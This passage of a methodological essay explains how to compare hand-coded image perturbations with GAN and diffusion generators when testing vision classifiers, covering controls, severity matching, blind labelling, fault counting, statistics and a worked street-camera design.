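A GAN without an encoder can't start from a photograph, so the tester can generate the seed images first, have people check their labels, and give the same images to the hand-coded method. All images should then go through the same resizing and file compression, since compression damage alone can change a prediction.

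Both methods also need to target the same condition, such as night. A comparison of hand-coded noise with generated backgrounds can't show whether a difference in results comes from what changed in the picture or from how the program changed it.

The tester should choose the generator, prompts and filters in a pilot, using images that are not in the main test. Alavi did this when comparing three editing methods, with a selection rule registered in advance and instructions written only for the pilot. The tester should also set the scoring rules before the main test. Alavi's program had to name the misleading cues in five datasets, and Alavi scored its answers against a list of keywords. The program succeeded on two datasets when words had to match exactly and on four when plurals also counted. Alavi had registered both rules and reported both results, but someone free to choose a rule afterwards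 could have reported only the higher score.

### Separating the search from the image source

Testing hand-coded perturbations and a learned generator, each with both random and guided search, can separate the effect of the search from that of the generator. Each of the four tests gets the same number of queries per seed, where a query is one run of the tested model on one image.

The random tests must use their whole budget too. Suppose a model errs on 1% of the altered copies of a seed. If the copies were independent, the chance of at least one error among 250 of them would be

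$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 0.92.$$

Copies of one seed resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but a search that tries 250 images still has a large advantage over a single random image.

The two guided tests should use the same search algorithm. The genetic algorithm in Maryam and colleagues' study, for example, can adjust exposure, contrast, colour and noise as easily as it adjusts a latent vector. The hand-coded search will adjust perhaps five numbers and the learned search hundreds. That is a real difference between the methods, so the tester should keep it.

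If $T$ is the number of true failures in each test, the effect of search on hand-coded images is

$$T_{\text{guided, hand}} - T_{\text{random, hand}},$$

and the effect of the image source without search is

$$T_{\text{random, learned}} - T_{\text{random, hand}}.$$

The choice between learned generators and hand-coded perturbations may matter a lot under random sampling and hardly at all under guided search, or the reverse, so a report should give the difference in results under both.

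### Queries and hours

A method can win on queries and lose badly on time. In Maryam and colleagues' test on teddy bears, with the larger step, the diffusion search needed an average of 6.63 rounds to cause a misclassification and the GAN search 26.38, with 25 images in each round. Combining these averages with the time per image and the number of true failures gives:

| | Diffusion model | GAN |
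|---|---|---|
| Searches | 87 | 85 |
| True failures | 46 | 23 |
| Queries per true failure | about 310 | about 2,440 |
| Generation time per true failure | about 10 minutes | about 50 seconds |

The diffusion model was about eight times better than the GAN per query, but the GAN was about twelve times better per hour. The per-query result matters more when each test of the model is slow, such as a long drive in a simulator. The per-hour result matters more for a small classifier, because generating the inputs takes nearly all the time.

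Hand-coded tests can be slower than learned generators. When Mzoughi and colleagues timed four tools on ImageNet, the hand-coded DeepHunter took 1,080 seconds per image and the learned generator AdvGAN took 60. DeepHunter's rotations and brightness changes take little compute, but its search repeatedly alters images and measures which neurons they activate. The reported hours should therefore cover everything the method needs, including training, filtering and unsuccessful searches. Human labelling time should go in a separate column, because a method with many false failures requires more of it.

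### The unedited control

Every learned generator changes an image slightly just by redrawing it. To measure that change separately, the tester runs an unedited control. A VAE encodes and decodes the seed image, while a diffusion editor regenerates it from its original caption, as Prabhu and colleagues did. The equivalent control for the hand-coded method is a run at severity zero through the same code and file format.

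Suppose the tested model recognises all 600 seeds but fails on 18 of the unedited controls and 90 of the edited images, with 15 seeds appearing in both groups of failures. A tester can confidently attribute at most 75 of the 90 failures to the edit, because redrawing alone was enough to cause a mistake in the other 15 cases.

*PRISM* (2025), which describes a generator of edited medical images, reports that a classifier's scores hardly changed under this control, but that the generator handled small text in the images poorly. That flaw need not affect a disease classifier, but it would affect a model that reads road signs, so the control has to be repeated for each task.

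Predictions can also stay the same while the scene shifts. *A Tilted Seesaw* (2026) gives a measure for this, the *condition drift*:

$$\Delta(x) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(\hat{x})\|$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\hat{x}$ is the version that has only been encoded and decoded, and $\phi$ extracts some property such as outlines, depth or a map of the objects. A drift of zero means the extracted property is unchanged. For a driving test, a sensible $\phi$ would extract a map of vehicles and lane markings.

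Running an image through the editor without an edit may still cause less damage than a real edit, which redraws more of the picture. Alavi therefore also asked the editor to redraw the same region with a prompt describing what was already there. Even then, according to a detector, the type of background changed in up to 23% of the accepted images. Testers should check that a supposedly neutral edit preserved the image's content before subtracting its effect.

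### Matching severity

Measurements by Becker and colleagues showed that severity numbers are not comparable across effects, and that changes equally strong by PSNR can differ in strength by LPIPS. The five levels of "Gaussian blur" don't even match between two standard programs.

A physical quantity is the best basis for matching where one exists. Photographers measure exposure in stops, and each stop halves the light. If the road surface has brightness $L_0$ in the seed and $L$ in the altered image, the change is

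$$s = \log_2(L_0/L)$$

stops. A road that goes from 0.20 to 0.05 is two stops darker. Image files store brightness on a curved scale, so the tester must convert the values to linear light before measuring.

The same idea works for fog. If a generated image halves the difference between the fog's colour and that of a car 50 metres away, the optical model gives a density of $\beta = \ln 2/50 \approx 0.014$ per metre, and the tester can set the coded fog to the same density.

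Some conditions, such as an unusual drawing style, have no obvious physical scale. For these, the tester can show people each method's edits at several strengths for a fixed short time and pick, for each method, the strength at which, say, 90% of them name the object correctly. This makes the two sets of images equally recognisable, so the tester can't count recognisability as an advantage of either method. If the tester matches the images on a physical scale instead, recognisability can still be measured and compared.

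Comparing how many failures two methods find is circular if their severities were set to give the tested model the same error rate. Suppose a tester adjusts a coded darkening and a learned night edit until the model fails on 20% of the images from each. The failure rates are equal because the tester made them equal. If the generator's artefacts confuse the model, the tester will also have lowered the edit's severity to compensate, so the error rate will not show the artefacts' effect. The tests could still be used to compare cost or the kinds of fault found.

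### Why false failures pile up

A small rate of label errors can invalidate a large share of the reported failures. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, 2% of them no longer show the seed's class, and the model errs on 3% of the rest.

Nearly all of the 20 changed images will count as failures, because a good model gives them their new label while the test scores against the old one. The other 980 produce about 29 real errors. Of the roughly 49 failures in total, about 20 (41%) are false, even though 98% of the labels were right.

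If $q$ is the share of images that have left their class and $e$ is the model's error rate on the others, the false share is about

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)e}.$$

Raw failure counts are less reliable for more accurate models. If 2% of the labels are wrong, 6% of the failures would be false for a model that errs 30% of the time, and 67% would be false for a model that errs 1% of the time.

Guided search makes this worse, because its fitness score rewards an image that has turned into another digit. The search also tries many candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 had left its class and the candidates were independent, a set of 250 would include at least one such image 22% of the time. An accurate model also switches from "9" to "4" at roughly the point where people do, so a search that pushes a 9 towards "4" may cross both boundaries almost together.

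### Blind labelling

Human raters have to decide the labels, and they should see each image on its own, without knowing the seed, the expected label, the method or the model's answer. They should choose from all the classes in the task (or a long list of likely ones), plus "none of these" and "can't tell". Three raters per image allow a majority decision, and images without a majority should stay in the total as a separate group.

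The set shown to raters should mix images from all four tests with unedited controls and untouched photographs. The untouched photographs measure the raters' mistakes. Alavi, for instance, replaced a planned automatic check because it rejected between 2% and 14% of unaltered images.

Raters also need to see images that the model classified correctly. Maryam and colleagues showed raters only misclassified images, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all the generated images still match their labels. An automatic check may also count some wrong answers as correct. If a 9 has become a 4 and the model still outputs "9", the check marks that output correct.

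In the example of 1,000 images, raters could label all 49 failures and a random 200 of the 951 passes. Each sampled pass represents about 4.8 images. If raters found one hidden error among the 200, testers would estimate about five among all 951 passes, although the true number could plausibly be as high as about 26. Testers should report hidden errors separately from true failures, because the seed's label no longer applies to those images.

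### Counting faults as well as failures

Developers fix faults, and one fault can produce thousands of failing images, so a count of failing images can greatly overstate the number of faults found. Software testers met this problem earlier with fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) ran every crashing input found for one program on 812 later versions to see which repair stopped the crash. The 57,044 inputs that a standard tool had counted as unique came from nine bugs. One bug accounted for 31,103 of the inputs and another for two.

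The choice of what to count also affected which tool seemed better. One fuzzer produced significantly more crashing inputs than another ($p = 10^{-10}$), but the difference in the number of bugs found was smaller and not quite significant ($p = 0.066$).

A vision model has no list of past repairs to check against. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) uses the usual substitute, which is to convert each failing image to a list of features with a trained network, compress the lists, and group images that lie close together. *CAFD* (2026) uses the same method and counts a fault as found if the test set contains at least one image from that fault's group. Image variety is a poor replacement for this fault count. In the 2021 paper, the best measure of variety had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the number of faults, and neuron coverage mostly had no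 correlation distinguishable from zero.

Groups of similar images are not necessarily separate faults, so the tester should try to repair them one at a time. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), the researchers retrained a model on 85% of the images in one group, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other groups:

| Task | Improvement on the same group | Improvement on other groups |
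|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 67 points | 21 points |
| Udacity driving images | 87 points | 19 points |

The gap is good evidence that the groups differ, though it comes from only three groups per task. The improvement on other groups could mean that some faults overlap, or just that extra training helps. *GIST* (2023) includes a similar check on images from a fuzzing tool. After retraining on one group, an image classifier correctly classified 74% to 100% of that group's images and about 10% or less of the others.

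Grouping can count one fault twice when the tester compares two image sources, because the feature network may separate grainy hand-coded images from smooth generated ones. To avoid this, the tester can check whether retraining on one method's failures also fixes the other's. This takes three copies of the model, one retrained on failures from hand-coded perturbations, one on failures from the learned generator and one on the same number of ordinary photographs. The tester then runs all three on new failures of both kinds. If the copy trained on hand-coded failures also passes most of the tests from the learned generator, and the copy trained on ordinary photographs doesn't, the two methods were mostly finding the same faults.

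The tester should rerun all the original tests after each repair, because repairing one fault can uncover another, as it did with Alavi's bird classifier.

### Repeated runs, pairs and sample size

Random choices affect every stage, from the first mutation to the final retraining. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) repeats the standard advice to compare fuzzers using 30 runs of fixed length, a Mann-Whitney test (which compares the ranks of the two sets of runs), and the effect size $\hat{A}_{12}$. This effect size is the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other, with ties counting as half. None of the studies it reviews had used 30 runs. Mzoughi and colleagues used ten, each on a separate set of 100 correctly classified seeds.

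Each repeat should rerun every step that could vary. When Alavi repeated only the last training step on the car images, accuracy on the hardest group had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Three runs of the whole procedure gave 64.8%, 74.4% and 76.8%.

Using the same seeds for both methods makes a paired analysis possible. Suppose the learned method finds a true failure for 60 of 500 seeds and the hand-coded method for 40, with 25 seeds in common. Then 35 seeds failed only under the learned method and 15 only under the hand-coded one. McNemar's test uses just those two numbers:

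$$\chi^2 = \frac{(35-15)^2}{35+15} = 8$$

This gives $p \approx 0.005$. Treating the two sets of seeds as unrelated would give about 0.035. The unit of analysis has to be the seed, not the image, because 50 failing versions of one photograph are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

Small samples of human ratings allow very little certainty. If raters accept 20 images out of 20, the lower end of the 95% interval is

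$$0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83,$$

so the true rate could be about 83%. Even 50 clean images out of 50 left Alavi with an upper limit of 5.8% on the error rate, using a one-sided interval. Since a label error rate of 2% can make 41% of the failures false, that limit is still too loose for an accurate model. Estimating a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 images.

### Real photographs as the final check

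The held-out photographs should show the target condition, and the testers should not use them to train the generator, write prompts or choose filters. The testers should use them for only one comparison. If they adjust a prompt after seeing the results, those photographs become pilot data, and the next comparison needs new ones.

These photographs can be used to check whether each method predicted how much accuracy the models would lose, and whether the faults it found also occur in real images. The first check should use only randomly sampled test images, because a guided search looks for errors and so can't estimate how common they are. It should also include accuracy on ordinary photographs as a rival prediction, because models that do better on those tend to do better under new conditions too. Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness to account for this.

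To confirm each fault on real photographs, the tester needs a description of it that anyone can apply, such as "pedestrian in front of headlights". The fault is confirmed if the model does worse on real photographs that fit the description than on otherwise similar ones that don't. If too few photographs fit, the fault remains unconfirmed.

### A worked design for brightness and night scenes

Suppose a city has classifiers that label the road user in a street-camera picture as a pedestrian, bicycle, car, bus or lorry. It wants to know how accurate they will be on underexposed daytime pictures and on pictures taken at night. The two conditions make a useful pair because simple arithmetic on pixel values can approximate underexposure, while night also changes where the light comes from.

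| | Underexposure | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded edit | divide linear light by four | darken, shift colours towards lamplight, add sensor noise |
| Learned edit | "same scene, two stops darker" | "same scene at night, street lamps and headlights on" |
| Severity check | road surface 1.75 to 2.25 stops darker | road surface within the range in pilot night photographs |
| Real photographs | 1,500 taken two stops underexposed | 1,500 taken at night |

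The testers draw a random sample of 800 daytime photographs from twenty cameras. They use pilot images from five other cameras to fix the prompts, filters and search settings. Images that fail the severity check still count as queries, so a generator that often misses the target produces fewer usable images from the same number of queries.

To predict accuracy, the testers have all 12 of the city's candidate classifiers label one randomly altered copy of each of the 800 photographs. To find faults, they take one main classifier and use 600 of the photographs it labels correctly as seeds. Each of the four tests gets 50 queries per seed, or 30,000 per test. If a seed produces several failures, the testers pick one at random to show the raters. The raters also see 200 passes from each test, 200 unedited controls and 200 untouched photographs.

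The whole procedure runs ten times. Raters label every selected failure from the first run and a random tenth of those from the other nine. The results table for night might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Measure | Random hand-coded | Guided hand-coded | Random learned | Guided learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds with a reported failure | 96 | 198 | 150 | 312 |
| Seeds with a confirmed true failure | 90 | 180 | 114 | 192 |
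| True failures per 1,000 queries | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Computing hours | 0.17 | 0.17 | 16.75 | 16.75 |
| True failures per hour | 540 | 1,080 | 6.8 | 11.5 |
| Distinct faults | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Faults also found in real night photographs | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Average error in predicted night accuracy, 12 models | 9 points | – | 4 points | – |

The hours are based on assumed times of 0.02 seconds per query for hand-coded images and 2.01 seconds for learned ones. A real report would also include the range over the ten runs, the results of the unedited control and a table in the same format for underexposure.

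Search added 90 true failures to the hand-coded tests and 78 to the learned ones, while using learned images instead of hand-coded ones added only 24 without search and 12 with it. If 70 seeds failed only under the guided learned test and 58 only under the guided hand-coded one, McNemar's test gives $p \approx 0.29$, so the difference of 12 could easily be chance. Someone who compared only guided learned tests with random hand-coded ones would see 312 failures against 96 and wrongly credit the generator.

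The hourly figures can't be extrapolated indefinitely, because a search runs out of seeds on which it can find something new. The testers should therefore also compare the two methods over equal hours. In 16.75 hours, the hand-coded search could make about 5,000 queries per seed instead of 50, and it might find more of the faults it missed. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) plots the number of distinct bugs found so far in each run against elapsed time, which would suit this comparison.

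Before opening the real photographs, the testers should write down which results would settle the question:

| Outcome | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Hand-coded images predict real accuracy as well as learned ones, and repairing their faults removes most learned failures | hand-coded tests, which find the same faults for less |
| Learned failures survive the repair of hand-coded ones, and the same faults occur in real photographs | the learned generator |
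| The learned generator's lead disappears after human labelling or the unedited control | hand-coded tests, if they find at least as many faults |
| Search adds much more than a change of image source | guided search with the cheaper source |
| Neither method predicts real accuracy better than accuracy on ordinary daytime photographs does | neither as a predictor, so the city should collect more real photographs |

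Evaluators need a threshold for preferring one method over the other. For example, they might prefer the learned generator as a predictor only if its average error is at least three points lower than that of the hand-coded perturbations and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. They should calculate that interval by resampling whole cameras rather than individual pictures, because pictures from one street share the same lamps and background.

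In the invented results, the learned generator does better for night, with two more confirmed faults and better predictions, provided that the five-point reduction passes the test and its extra failures remain after the cross-repair. The fixed rule could do better for underexposure. If the coded images predicted an accuracy of 88%, the learned images predicted 85%, and accuracy on the real photographs was 88%, the city should use the fixed rule for exposure and the generator only for night.
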